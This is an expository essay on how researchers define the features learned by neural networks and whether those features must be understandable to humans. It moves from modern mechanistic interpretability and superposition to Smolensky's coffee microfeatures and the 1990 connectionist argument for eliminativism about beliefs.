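# Must the features learned by neural networks be understandable to humans?

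## What a feature is, and where the definitions disagree

A feature is a property that an artificial neural network represents and uses, such as the presence of a curve in a photograph or the fact that a word is a verb. The network learns its features during training, without engineers specifying them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that explains trained networks by analyzing their internal computation, treat features as their basic unit of explanation. For example, they might say that an image classifier labels a picture "dog" because earlier parts of the network have detected fur, a snout and floppy ears.

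Researchers have long disputed whether people could understand every true explanation of a neural network. In the 1980s, connectionists, who modelled the mind with networks of simple units, worked with microfeatures, which were finer than the concepts people use to describe a task and often had no name. Paul Smolensky built the best-known example around a cup of coffee. Philosophers then asked what microfeatures would mean for folk psychology, the everyday explanation of behaviour by beliefs and desires. Researchers today define a feature in two ways. The human-concept definition includes only properties that people can understand, while the permissive definition includes whatever the network represents and uses, whether or not anyone understands it.

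### Units, layers and activation space

A neural network consists of layers of units, also called neurons. Each unit takes numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the products and a constant called the bias. It then applies a fixed function to the sum, and the result is the unit's activation. One common function, the ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. For example, if a ReLU unit with no bias receives 0.5 and 0.2, and its weights are 2 and −1, the sum is 0.8 and so is the activation. With weights −1 and 2, the sum would be −0.1 and the activation zero. Training adjusts the weights and biases, example by example, until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones.

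The activations of all the units in a layer, for one input, form an activation pattern. If a layer has two units with activations 0.6 and 0.8, the pattern is (0.6, 0.8), which can be plotted as a point on graph paper. Plotting the pattern of a 500-unit layer would take 500 axes. The space with one axis per unit is called the layer's activation space (state space in older texts), and every input puts the layer at some point in it.

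A single unit corresponds to one axis, while a slanted direction combines several units in fixed proportions. To measure how far a pattern extends along a direction, we multiply the two lists of numbers entry by entry and add the products. The pattern (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.36 + 0.64 = 1 along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and 0.6 along the first axis. A unit in the next layer computes the same kind of sum, with its weights as the direction. The next layer can therefore pick up anything that lies along a direction in a single step, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They cite a famous example from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words in a language model. Subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gives a result near "queen", which suggests that gender has a direction.

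### Vehicle and content

The word "feature" has long had two conflicting uses. It can mean a part of a network or a property of the network's input. In *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams (2024) collected examples from two of the field's most influential texts. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) write that "Features are connected by weights", which implies that features are parts of the network, since weights connect only those. But they also describe neurons "dedicated to recognizing dog related features, including heads", and those features are in the photograph. Elhage and colleagues mostly use the word for properties of the input, like the colour red or a dog snout, but they also call curve detectors, which are neurons, "a feature".

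Williams clarifies this with a distinction from the philosophy of mind. The vehicle of a representation is the part or state of the system that carries it, and the content is what it represents. On a map, the printed lines are vehicles and the territory is the content. A network's vehicles might be single units, directions or clusters of patterns in activation space, and their contents might be "curve", "vowel" or "dog snout". If "feature" refers only to the property and "vehicle" to the component, we can separate the question of which properties a network represents from the question of where and how it represents them. A mistake about where and how a network represents properties can lead to a wrong answer about which properties it represents.

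For a feature to represent something, it must do more than correlate with it. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes a case involving BERT, a language model from Google. A probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's activations, can predict a word's part of speech from BERT's activations with more than 97 per cent accuracy. This accuracy does not establish that BERT represents parts of speech, because other researchers found that comparable probes also learn random labels with no linguistic meaning. When a further group removed the information on which the part-of-speech probes relied, BERT predicted words almost as well as before, so it apparently made little use of that information.

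The evidence for curve detectors is much better. Olah and colleagues studied them in InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google. Images generated to excite these units as strongly as possible were full of curves, and the photographs that excited them most contained curves at the expected angle. When the researchers rotated a photograph, one unit gradually stopped firing and the unit tuned to the next angle started. The strongest incoming weights formed the shape of a curve, and the later units that drew on the curve detectors responded to circles and spirals. Finally, the researchers set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, and the copy behaved much like the original. Probes don't show how a network computes a representation or what it uses it for, as this work on the weights does.

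### Three working definitions

Which properties of an input deserve the name "feature"? Elhage and colleagues tried three answers and found fault with all of them.

The broadest definition counts any function of the input as a feature. Two years earlier, the glossary of *Zoom In* had defined a feature almost this broadly, as any rule that assigns a single number to each input. This is too broad, because cat and car look like two features and "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" look like mixtures, yet all four are functions of the input. The properties that had interested the researchers also appeared repeatedly in separately trained networks, which we would have no reason to expect of an arbitrary function.

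A stricter definition limits features to properties that people can understand. The examples that prompted the term, such as curves, snouts and the gender of a noun, all fit this definition. The paper's only counterexample is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. If AlphaFold has discovered some chemical structure that helps its predictions, chemists may well fail to understand it at first, and it would be odd to conclude that the network has no feature there. The case is hypothetical but hard to dismiss, since what the network uses does not depend on what chemists know. A defender could reply that a structure chemists come to understand in ten years was understandable all along. But "understandable" would then mean understandable by somebody, someday, and nobody could say today which parts of a network contain features.

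Elhage and colleagues preferred a definition that doesn't depend on human understanding. They defined a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron of its own. Small networks have to use the same neuron for more than one property, while a large network has enough neurons to separate them. Curves qualify as a feature because neurons that detect them appear in every capable vision model that researchers have checked closely. Elhage and colleagues admit that the definition is "slightly circular". A poster on an online forum made the complaint more bluntly in *In the context of AI interp. What is a feature exactly?*, asking what sort of thing a large enough network would give a neuron to. The definition is also hard to apply, because it requires a network that usually nobody has built. Elhage and colleagues wrote their paper with this definition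 in mind, but advised against getting attached to any definition too early.

### Definition or discovery

Introductory surveys of the field disagree on whether to define features as human concepts. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) defines a feature as "a human-interpretable input property" that a language model encodes in its activations. For example, given the word "dog", the model may extract "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) instead define features as the fundamental units of a network's representations, which cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors. They reject a human-centred definition because changes to an image that no person can see are enough to fool a classifier, which suggests to them that networks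 rely on patterns foreign to human perception. They also expect the features of more capable models to drift further from human intuition.

The two definitions can disagree even about everyday concepts. Rai and colleagues include "pet" in their list. But if a network built "pet" from two independent factors, "animal" and "lives with people", then under Bereska and Gavves's definition "pet" would be a compound and only those two factors would be features.

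More importantly, the choice of definition determines whether the claim that a network's features are understandable can be tested. The human-concept definition makes the claim true by definition, so no experiment could count against it, while the permissive definition leaves it to be settled by evidence. Olah and colleagues separated the definition of a feature from the claim fairly clearly. Their glossary has a separate entry for a "meaningful feature", one that genuinely responds to a property people can articulate. After spending thousands of hours on individual neurons, they claimed that the features of networks typically are meaningful, but labelled the claim speculative.

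Later authors have often been less careful, and usage remains unsettled. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) keeps the wording about fundamental units. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines features as "directions in activation space corresponding to interpretable concepts", which makes a feature a vehicle, but only if humans can interpret its content. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), a feature is a unit in a sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The paper treats the relation between these units and human concepts as a separate question. Joshi and colleagues separate features from meaning most fully. They define a feature as "simply a subspace", meaning a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent in a space of activations,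 and require additional evidence to show that it means anything. They count four things that researchers call features, all of which are vehicles: single neurons, directions, dictionary elements and the nodes of circuits. They think the ambiguity reflects a real disagreement about the right level at which to analyse a network.

Both definitions can occur in one document. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) first defines concepts as distinct, reusable units of information that "need not admit a natural human description". In the next section, it uses "feature" for any representation that corresponds to a human-interpretable concept. The formal definition a few lines later drops that condition and defines a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. A direction that represents a concept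 humans can't interpret is therefore a feature under the formal definition but not under the earlier one.

### Three meanings of "understandable"

Some of the disagreement is about the word "understandable". A feature may count as understandable because its content has a name in ordinary language, such as "curve" or "snout", because people can grasp the content after study even if it has no name, or because the content belongs to folk psychology. People who write about networks often shift between these standards.

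High-low frequency detectors show that a feature can lack an everyday name and still be understandable after study. Olah and colleagues found these units in the early layers of InceptionV1 and did not understand them at first. The units respond when one side of their patch of the image is full of fine detail and the other side is smooth. They seem to help the network find the edges of objects, especially against an out-of-focus background. English has no everyday word for this property, and nobody had predicted that a network would detect it, but a sentence or two explains it. Joshi and colleagues expect that some of what interpreters find will need new words. A feature that stayed opaque after any amount of study would be a harder case. Barez and colleagues cite recent work suggesting that some meaningful computations may have no faithful description in natural language.

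Folk psychology, by contrast, explains behaviour by people's attitudes towards whole propositions. When Ann takes an umbrella, her neighbour explains it by her belief that it will rain and her wish to stay dry. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) take up the philosopher David Chalmers's complaint that talk of "features" hides differences in both content and attitude. A network might represent Paris, or it might represent that Paris is the capital of France, and these are different kinds of content. Attitudes differ too, since believing that the house is on fire is very different from intending to set it on fire. They also report a requirement that other philosophers have set for beliefs in language models, that a state which carries information counts as a belief only if it drives behaviour that fits its content.

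A content can be described in ordinary words and still lie outside folk psychology. Ann may say that she recognised her dog by its ears, but she will not mention a detector for curves with a radius of 60 pixels, even though every word of that description is familiar. Olah and colleagues found roughly such a detector in InceptionV1. A network full of contents that folk psychology has no name for may therefore be perfectly intelligible to someone who studies it. Any argument from such contents to the conclusion that beliefs do not exist needs a further premise about what beliefs are.

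### Polysemantic units and superposition

Many units look hard to understand by all three standards when examined one at a time. InceptionV1 has a unit, 4e:55, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic because it responds to several unrelated properties. Polysemantic units make a network's connections hard to interpret, because if a unit with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

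The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer encodes more features than it has units by using overlapping directions in activation space. For example, a layer with two units could represent three properties: "dog" as (1, 0), "cat" as (0, 1) and "car" as (0.6, 0.8). Someone who records only the first unit will see it respond to dogs, at 1, and to cars, at 0.6, and will conclude that it detects "dog or car". A unit in the next layer can still pick out cars if it has weights of 0.6 and 0.8, a bias of −0.8 and a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Before the ReLU, a car gives 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, a dog gives −0.2 and a cat gives 0, so of the three only a car activates the unit. But a dog and a cat together produce (1, 1), which gives 1.4 − 0.8 = 0.6 and activates the car unit when there is no car. The encoding therefore works only if dogs and cats rarely appear in the same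 picture.

Elhage and colleagues tested whether training produces such arrangements on its own. They trained small networks to compress a list of feature values *x* into fewer numbers, *h* = *Wx*, and then reconstruct the list as ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*), where *W* holds the weights and *b* the biases. Each feature is absent with a fixed probability, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

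In their smallest case, the network has a single number in which to store two features. With *W* = [1, 0], it stores only the first feature. With *W* = [1, −1], it stores the first minus the second, so a positive number signals the first feature and a negative number the second. If only the first is present, at 0.8, the network stores 0.8 and restores (0.8, 0) without error. If only the second is present, at 0.5, it stores −0.5 and restores (0, 0.5). When both are present at those values, it stores 0.3 and wrongly restores (0.3, 0). But if each feature is independently absent nine times out of ten, both are present in only one input in a hundred. If both also matter equally, the average squared error of the shared scheme is about 0.003, against 0.031 for a network that drops the second feature and always outputs its average value.

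As the researchers varied the sparsity and importance of the features, the trained networks switched abruptly from one way of representing them to another. With five features and two dimensions, a network trained on dense data gave the two most important features a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon. Larger spaces have room for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The researchers say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks, but Olah and colleagues had already found a suggestive example in one, InceptionV1. One of its layers contains a clean car detector, which responds to wheels below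 and windows above, and the next layer spreads "car" over several units that mainly detect dogs.

### The network's content or the reader's mistake

One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs, and nobody has a concept that covers all three. Anyone who assumes that single units are the basic carriers of content, which the philosopher Nicholas Shea calls the microfeatural assumption, must either credit the network with an alien concept or look for a hidden likeness between cats and cars. Olah and colleagues looked for a likeness and found none. The images they generated for the unit showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, each recognisable by itself. If superposition is the right account, the unit seemed strange because it was read in isolation. By contrast, closer study of the high-low frequency detectors confirmed that they did have unfamiliar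 content.

For some layers, one can prove that single units are the wrong place to look for features. Elhage and colleagues describe a thought experiment with layers such as word embeddings, which don't apply a ReLU or similar function to each unit. If we multiply the layer's activations by any invertible matrix and build the inverse into the weights that follow, the network's outputs stay exactly the same. But the units now have different activations, so whatever someone had read off them individually is gone. Since the change made no difference to the computation, what they read off can hardly have belonged to the network. Where a ReLU does act on each unit separately, this change no longer preserves the outputs, and reading single units becomes at least a sensible thing to try.

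Someone free to pick any direction can also keep searching until they find one that looks familiar. Joshi and colleagues warn against projecting human concepts onto alien structure, and cite a finding that automatic interpretability scores can be high even for random structure. Sparse autoencoders do not remove this problem. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) notes that the directions they find are not a unique decomposition of a network's activity, so the same activations can also be decomposed into different sets of directions. Williams and colleagues doubt that a single true decomposition exists, and would judge rival ones by how well they serve a given purpose, such as controlling a model's outputs or predicting how it will generalise. But even someone who accepts several decompositions can rule out some vehicles, as the scrambled embedding shows.

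Every report of strange content in a network therefore leaves open whether the content is really the network's or the researcher chose the wrong vehicle. To find out, one has to test whether later layers use the vehicle and whether altering it changes the output as one would expect from its supposed content. One also has to check whether a different vehicle passes the same tests and has content that people already have a word for.

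## Smolensky's coffee example: concepts built from microfeatures

The connectionists of the 1980s took the word "microfeature" from Geoffrey Hinton and the parallel distributed processing (PDP) group, which published two volumes of models in 1986. In these models a concept is usually a pattern of activity over many units rather than a single unit, and each unit takes part in many patterns. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) cited work by Hinton and his colleagues for this idea and based a general account of the mind on it. He mostly used the term "subconceptual features", while some commentators in the same issue of the journal preferred "microfeatures".

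Two of the group's models show what microfeatures were in practice. For the first, Rumelhart, Smolensky, McClelland and Hinton asked people to describe imagined rooms using 40 features, such as "has a ceiling" and "contains a toilet". They gave the network one unit per feature and computed the weights from the answers. No unit stood for "kitchen" or "bathroom". But when they turned on the units for a ceiling and an oven, the network settled into a state with the coffee pot unit on and the computer unit off. For the second, Rumelhart and McClelland trained a network to turn English verbs into the past tense. It represented "go" as a large pattern over phonetic features, which describe sounds by the position of the lips and tongue. One of these features was "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness".

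People chose the microfeatures in both models. The experimenters chose the 40 room features, and the modellers adapted the phonetic ones from existing theories of speech. InceptionV1's curve detectors, by contrast, emerged in training. Smolensky knew that a network's hidden units, which lie between input and output, could develop representations that nobody had chosen. He hoped that researchers would learn to analyse them, but in 1988 he could report only modest success.

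### The conceptual and subconceptual levels

Smolensky argued against what he called the symbolic paradigm, which models the mind as a program that manipulates symbols with roughly the meanings of English words. He accepted this model for conscious rule-following, such as a physics beginner working through a problem one equation at a time, but rejected it for perception, fluent speech and the hunches of experts. He attributed these to an "intuitive processor", which he took to be a connectionist network.

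The conceptual level describes a system with the concepts that people consciously use to think about the task. The subconceptual level describes it with the activations of individual units and the weights between them. In the past-tense model, "go" and "went" belong to the conceptual level and the phonetic features to the subconceptual one. Smolensky's main claim was that only the subconceptual level allows a complete, formal and precise account of intuition. Any workable description in everyday concepts would be incomplete, informal or only approximate.

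Smolensky based this view on a trade-off between simple meanings and simple operations. A symbolic program can give its symbols simple meanings because the programmer can make the operations on them as complicated as necessary, but a connectionist unit can perform only one simple, fixed operation. If each unit stood for a word, and each weight for how strongly two words are associated, the network might predict how quickly people name words, but Smolensky thought it could never answer questions or judge grammar. He concluded that such simple operations require more complicated meanings, so a concept must be a pattern over many units.

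That is an argument for spreading each concept over many units. It does not show what the individual units represent, or whether they represent anything on their own. Smolensky assumed they do, and Shea later criticised this assumption.

### Taking the cup away from the coffee

The coffee example came from an opponent, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. At a 1984 debate, he proposed finding a network's representation of coffee by taking its representation of a cup with coffee and subtracting its representation of a cup without coffee. Smolensky carried this out for an imaginary network with units for features such as "hot liquid" and "burnt odor".

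Each column of the table is a pattern of ones and zeros, with 1 for an active unit. The first six microfeatures are Smolensky's, slightly shortened. He mentioned a can, a tree and a man as other contexts but listed no features for them, so the last three rows, for a can of ground coffee, are only an illustration.

| Microfeature | Cup with coffee | Cup without coffee | Coffee (cup) | Can with coffee | Can without coffee | Coffee (can) |
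|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown liquid with flat top | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brown liquid with curved sides and bottom | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brown liquid touching porcelain | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hot liquid | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Burnt odor | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Upright container with a handle | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dry brown granules | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
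| Granules touching metal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Metal container with a lid | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Subtracting the empty cup removes the feature for a container with a handle and leaves five active features. These represent coffee as it is in a cup, with a flat top and curved sides. Doing the same with the can leaves three active features, and only the burnt odor appears in both results. Coffee growing on a tree might not share even that, because it is unroasted. So no single pattern represents coffee in every context.

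Smolensky expected the coffee patterns in a realistic network to overlap much more, as members of a family resemble one another. The overlap matters because later units can use it. A unit with a positive weight from "burnt odor" and no other input would respond equally to coffee in the cup and in the can. A unit that detected something to drink might rely on "hot liquid" instead, and would respond only to the cup.

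The subtraction also doesn't isolate the coffee cleanly. It assigns "brown liquid touching porcelain" to the coffee, although this feature describes the contact between the coffee and the cup rather than either one alone. And an empty cup may have features that a full one lacks, such as a visible bottom. If we added a unit for that feature, the pattern for coffee would contain a −1.

Similar arithmetic leads from "king" to "queen" in word embeddings. It works to the extent that the difference between male and female is the same for monarchs as for other people, so that one direction can represent gender across contexts. In Smolensky's example, coffee has no such constant direction. If concepts in real networks behave the same way, a researcher who finds a "coffee direction" using sentences about cups may fail to detect coffee in sentences about warehouses.

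### Below the concept, but still in English

Every microfeature in the example is an English phrase, and a child could understand most of them. "Porcelain" and "liquid" are concepts in the same way that "coffee" is, so the list breaks one everyday concept into several others. Smolensky conceded this in passing: "We should really use subconceptual features".

The phonetic features of the past-tense model are a better example. Ordinary speakers never think about roundedness preceded by frontalness when they say "went", so the feature lies below the concepts they consciously use. But a phonetician can explain it in a minute, and its components came from phoneticians' theories. Like the high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1, it has no everyday name but is understandable after a little study. Smolensky's lower level consists of features people don't consciously think about while doing a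 task, which is a much weaker condition than being unable to understand them.

Some commentators doubted that fine-grained contents were distinctive of connectionism. The philosophers Louise Antony and Joseph Levine pointed out that symbolic theories had long used them. Some linguists had broken the meaning of "kill" into more basic elements that few native speakers would recognise, and phonologists analyse words into sounds and sounds into smaller units. The philosopher William Lycan asked why a unit that represents roundedness should not count as a symbol for a concept, since the symbolic approach doesn't require people to have a word for the concept.

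In his reply to the commentaries, Smolensky moved closer to the idea of features that people would struggle to understand. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus had stressed that microfeatures need not mean the same thing in every context. Smolensky agreed, and added that the features networks develop in their hidden units tend to depend on context far more than those in the coffee example. He also expected the typical learned feature to be more obscure than the phonetic features, which would make interpreting single units "a messy business". The coffee example can't support this prediction about learned features, because Smolensky made up both the network and its features.

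### Does the pattern have parts?

Pylyshyn and the philosopher Jerry Fodor made a different objection in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They granted that connectionist networks have representations, but argued that only classical, symbolic systems are committed to representations built from parts, as sentences are built from words. They also required the content of the whole to depend on the contents of its parts and on how the parts are put together. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* illustrates this requirement with "Mary loves John", whose content depends on the content of "loves" but not on that of "neighbor".

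Sentence-like structure would explain why anyone who can think that Mary loves John can also think that John loves Mary, since the two thoughts have the same parts in different places. But a plain sum of patterns is the same for both thoughts. If the pattern for Mary is (1, 0) and the pattern for John is (0, 1), the sum is (1, 1) whoever loves whom. The coffee example avoids this problem only because some of its units, such as the one for brown liquid touching porcelain, already represent a relation between two things.

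Smolensky replied that the objection applies only to networks that use one unit for a whole concept. He argued that a distributed pattern has parts at both levels. The pattern for "cup with coffee" contains a pattern for coffee and a pattern for the cup, each made up of the activities of single units. Unlike words, these parts have only approximate boundaries and change with their surroundings. The word "coffee" is the same in "cup with coffee" and "can with coffee", where only the words around it differ, but in the network the context changes the coffee pattern itself.

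To represent order, Smolensky developed a method that uses tensor products. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* lists it among the attempts to bring elements of symbolic processing into neural networks. The network has patterns for roles as well as people, and it multiplies each number in a person's pattern by each number in the pattern for their role. Suppose Mary is (1, 0), John is (0, 1), the role of lover is (1, 0) and the role of beloved is (0, 1). Then Mary as lover is (1, 0, 0, 0) and John as beloved is (0, 0, 0, 1), so "Mary loves John" is their sum, (1, 0, 0, 1). "John loves Mary" is (0, 1, 1, 0). The two thoughts now have different patterns, though both are built from the same patterns for people and roles, and further multiplication recovers who has which role.

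This did not satisfy Fodor and his co-authors. The written sentence "Mary loves John" contains the word "Mary", which a program can act on, but in a summed pattern the vector for Mary need not exist separately, so they doubted that it could cause anything. Nearly ten years later, in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, Fodor (1997) still maintained that Smolensky's solution did not work.

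Antony and Levine turned the worry into a dilemma. If the parts help to explain what the network does, the network is simply a way of building a symbolic system. If they don't, their presence is an accident. Smolensky called this kind of reasoning the "Extremist Fallacy". He thought the parts could explain the network's behaviour approximately, because similar patterns for coffee have similar effects, much as identical symbols have identical effects.

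This is a coherent position, but the coffee example does not establish it. Smolensky himself subtracts one cup's pattern from another's, which the network never does. Whether coffee is part of the network's representation, or only of his analysis, depends on whether later units respond to what the coffee patterns have in common, and his imaginary network has no later units.

### An approximation that explains

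Smolensky compared descriptions that use everyday concepts to Newtonian mechanics, and descriptions of units and weights to quantum mechanics. He admitted that, taken literally, Newton's theory is false if quantum theory is true. Yet it explains and predicts the motion of ordinary objects very well, and quantum theory shows why it works and where it stops working. He thought conceptual descriptions were likewise strictly inaccurate but indispensable within their range.

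A network that Smolensky built with Mary Riley shows what he had in mind. It answers questions about a simple electric circuit, such as what happens to the voltages when a resistance increases. Its knowledge is spread over many units, each encoding a small combination of changes that the laws of physics allow. Given a well-posed question and unlimited time, the network always answers correctly, as if Ohm's law were programmed into it. Given contradictory information, it satisfies as many constraints as it can, breaking Ohm's law if it has to. So someone who says that the network "knows Ohm's law" will predict its answers perfectly on well-posed questions but go wrong on contradictory ones.

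Smolensky wrote mainly about theories in cognitive science and said little about beliefs and desires as such, but his view extends fairly naturally to folk psychology, which also describes people with familiar concepts. He expected conceptual descriptions to fit conscious reasoning closely and intuition only roughly. If Ann consciously reasoned her way to taking the umbrella, her neighbour's explanation should be close to the truth. A similar explanation of how she recognises her dog would be much cruder. The philosopher Stephen Stich went much further in *From connectionism to eliminativism*, concluding that if Smolensky's project succeeded, mental symbols would turn out not to exist.

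How good the approximation is remains an empirical question. The computer scientist David Touretzky illustrated this in his commentary with a thermostat. The rule "if the room is colder than the setting, turn on the furnace" describes the device well, and nobody would give it up because the switch bounces for a few milliseconds as it closes. Touretzky asked whether the effects that only a subconceptual theory can explain are as trivial as that bounce, or whether they shape something as important as the structure of language. He thought connectionist models in 1988 were still too limited to provide convincing evidence that the effects were large.

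## A network that stores propositions: the argument for eliminativism

Smolensky compared everyday concepts to Newtonian mechanics, which remained useful after physicists had replaced it. In his 1988 commentary, Stich preferred a comparison with the caloric theory of heat. In the late eighteenth century, Antoine Lavoisier explained heat as an elastic fluid called caloric, which entered bodies in proportion to their temperature. The theory was successful for many years, and Sadi Carnot relied on it when he formulated the second law of thermodynamics. But once physicists could explain heat better by the motion of molecules, they concluded that caloric did not exist.

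Stich expected that mental symbols would also turn out not to exist if Smolensky's project succeeded. When a symbolic model learns what an echidna is, it adds a symbol for echidnas to its memory. A network instead adjusts weights throughout, and usually no identifiable group of units comes to stand for echidnas. Stich thought folk psychology faced the same problem, but for lack of space he argued only about symbols. Two years later, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) made the case against beliefs in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, using a network small enough to print in full.

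### Sixteen sentences about dogs, cats and fish

Network A has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Its inputs are sentences such as "Dogs have fur", coded as 16 ones and zeros, the first eight for the animal and the last eight for the property. An output close to 1 means "true" and one close to 0 means "false". Ramsey and colleagues trained the network on ten true sentences and six false ones using backpropagation, a method that adjusts each weight according to how much it contributed to the error. They stopped training when the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one.

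The table shows the codes and the correct answers. A dash marks a combination they did not use, and "new" marks a sentence they kept out of training and tested afterwards.

| Property | Code | Dogs (11000011) | Cats (11001100) | Fish (11110000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 00001111 | true | true | – |
| Paws | 00110011 | true | true | – |
| Fleas | 00111111 | true | true | false |
| Legs | 00111100 | true | true (new) | false |
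| Scales | 00110000 | false | false (new) | true |
| Fins | 00001100 | false | false | true |
| Gills | 00000011 | – | false | true |
| Eggs (Network B only) | 11001000 | – | – | true |

Network A answered both new sentences correctly. It accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales".

Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B in the same way on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights and biases differed from those of Network A in many places, and they could not point to any part of Network B that held the extra fact. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because training usually starts from random weights, and two networks that start from different weights will normally end up different throughout, even if they learn the same sentences.

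### What folk psychology expects of a belief

Ramsey and colleagues argue that folk psychology is committed to propositional modularity. On this view, beliefs are functionally discrete, meaning roughly that a person can gain or lose them one at a time. They are also semantically interpretable, meaning each has content, and they cause behaviour and other beliefs.

In one example of discreteness, Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, but nothing else. In *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, the philosopher Frances Egan (1995) points out that this can't be strictly true, because anyone who forgets that he unplugged the phone also forgets that he unplugged something. She still accepts the general idea.

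Inspector Clouseau's reasoning illustrates how beliefs act as causes. The butler says that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, so he concludes that the butler is lying. He may have relied on the first belief, the second, or both. According to folk psychology, there is normally a fact about which of these happened, even if nobody ever finds out.

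Many older models of memory fit this description. In a semantic network, a type of model from around 1970, each proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts involved. A modeller can delete "Cats have paws" without changing the rest, and can check whether a particular search of the memory reached the node for that proposition.

Nobody can do this with Network A. Many weights and several hidden units contribute to each answer, and each of them also helps to store other sentences. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether such a network relied on "Dogs have legs" or on "Cats have fur" when it accepted "Cats have legs".

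### The argument in steps

1. Folk psychology treats a belief as a functionally discrete, semantically interpretable state that causes behaviour and other beliefs.
2. A network like Network A stores all its propositions together in its weights and biases, so it has no discrete state for each proposition.
3. Suppose that human memory is a network of this kind, and that the network is a theory of the mind itself, not of the hardware on which the brain runs a symbolic program.
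4. Then human memory contains no states of the kind that folk psychology calls beliefs.
5. If a better theory contains nothing similar enough to the things an older theory posited, those things do not exist.
6. Nothing in such a network is similar enough to a belief.
7. Therefore there are no beliefs.

Ramsey and colleagues defend only the conditional claim that if the supposition in step 3 is true, there are no beliefs. They thought it was too early to say whether the supposition is true. As they note, a reader who is certain that people have beliefs can conclude instead that human memory is not such a network. The objection that Network A is a toy doesn't refute the conditional claim either. If networks of this kind could never model human memory, the claim would still be true, but nothing would follow about beliefs.

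Steps 5 and 6 are necessary because theories often turn out to be wrong about things that exist. Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, but Copernicus did not show that there are no planets. Nor did physicists conclude that temperature doesn't exist when they identified it with the average energy of moving molecules. Ramsey and colleagues call such changes ontologically conservative, and changes like the rejection of caloric ontologically radical. They know of no general rule for telling the two apart. It depends on whether the old and new posits seem deeply different, which they admit is "a judgment call".

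Ramsey and colleagues support their judgment with a point Fodor suggested to them. In folk psychology, people who believe that dogs have fur form a natural group, about which we can generalise. Networks A and B both store this information, and so would indefinitely many others trained on slightly different lists. But they say these networks have nothing in common that a connectionist could use in a general law.

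### No beliefs, or unfamiliar contents?

Ramsey and colleagues argue for strong eliminativism, the view that beliefs do not exist. Weak eliminativism holds that minds have contents, but contents quite unlike those that folk psychology ascribes to them. Microfeatures seem to support the weak form, and it is easy to mistake this for support for the strong one.

Ramsey and colleagues encourage this a little. They restrict their argument to networks whose hidden units are hard to interpret as symbols, and they call these units "subsymbolic", a word they take from Smolensky. But the argument depends mainly on how the network stores its propositions, so it would apply equally to a network whose units all had obvious meanings.

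The codes in the table make it possible to build one. Every property of dogs and cats has at least four ones in its code, while every property of fish has two or three. A network can therefore classify every sentence in the table correctly with only two hidden units. An "either" unit turns on if the animal is a fish or the property has at least four ones, and a "both" unit turns on if both conditions hold. The output is "true" when the "either" unit is on and the "both" unit is off. "Dogs have fur" turns on only the "either" unit, so the output is "true". "Fish have legs" turns on both units and "Dogs have scales" turns on neither, so the output for each is "false".

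Network A may or may not have learned anything like this. But everything the two-unit network represents is easy to understand, because it only has to distinguish fish from other animals and fish properties from the rest. It still fails the test of discreteness as clearly as Network A does. It has no separate state for "Dogs have fur", and nobody could remove that sentence by deleting a unit or a weight without changing other answers. It would even accept "Fish have eggs" without any training on it.

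A program can also store unfamiliar contents separately. A linguist could write one that forms past tenses from a list of rules about rounded and frontal sounds, with each rule on its own line. English speakers would find the rules unfamiliar, but the linguist could delete any of them separately and see which ones the program had used for a given verb. So finding microfeatures in a mind wouldn't by itself show that it lacks beliefs. One would also have to show that the mind doesn't combine them into states with familiar contents, and Smolensky thought that networks do combine them this way, at least approximately.

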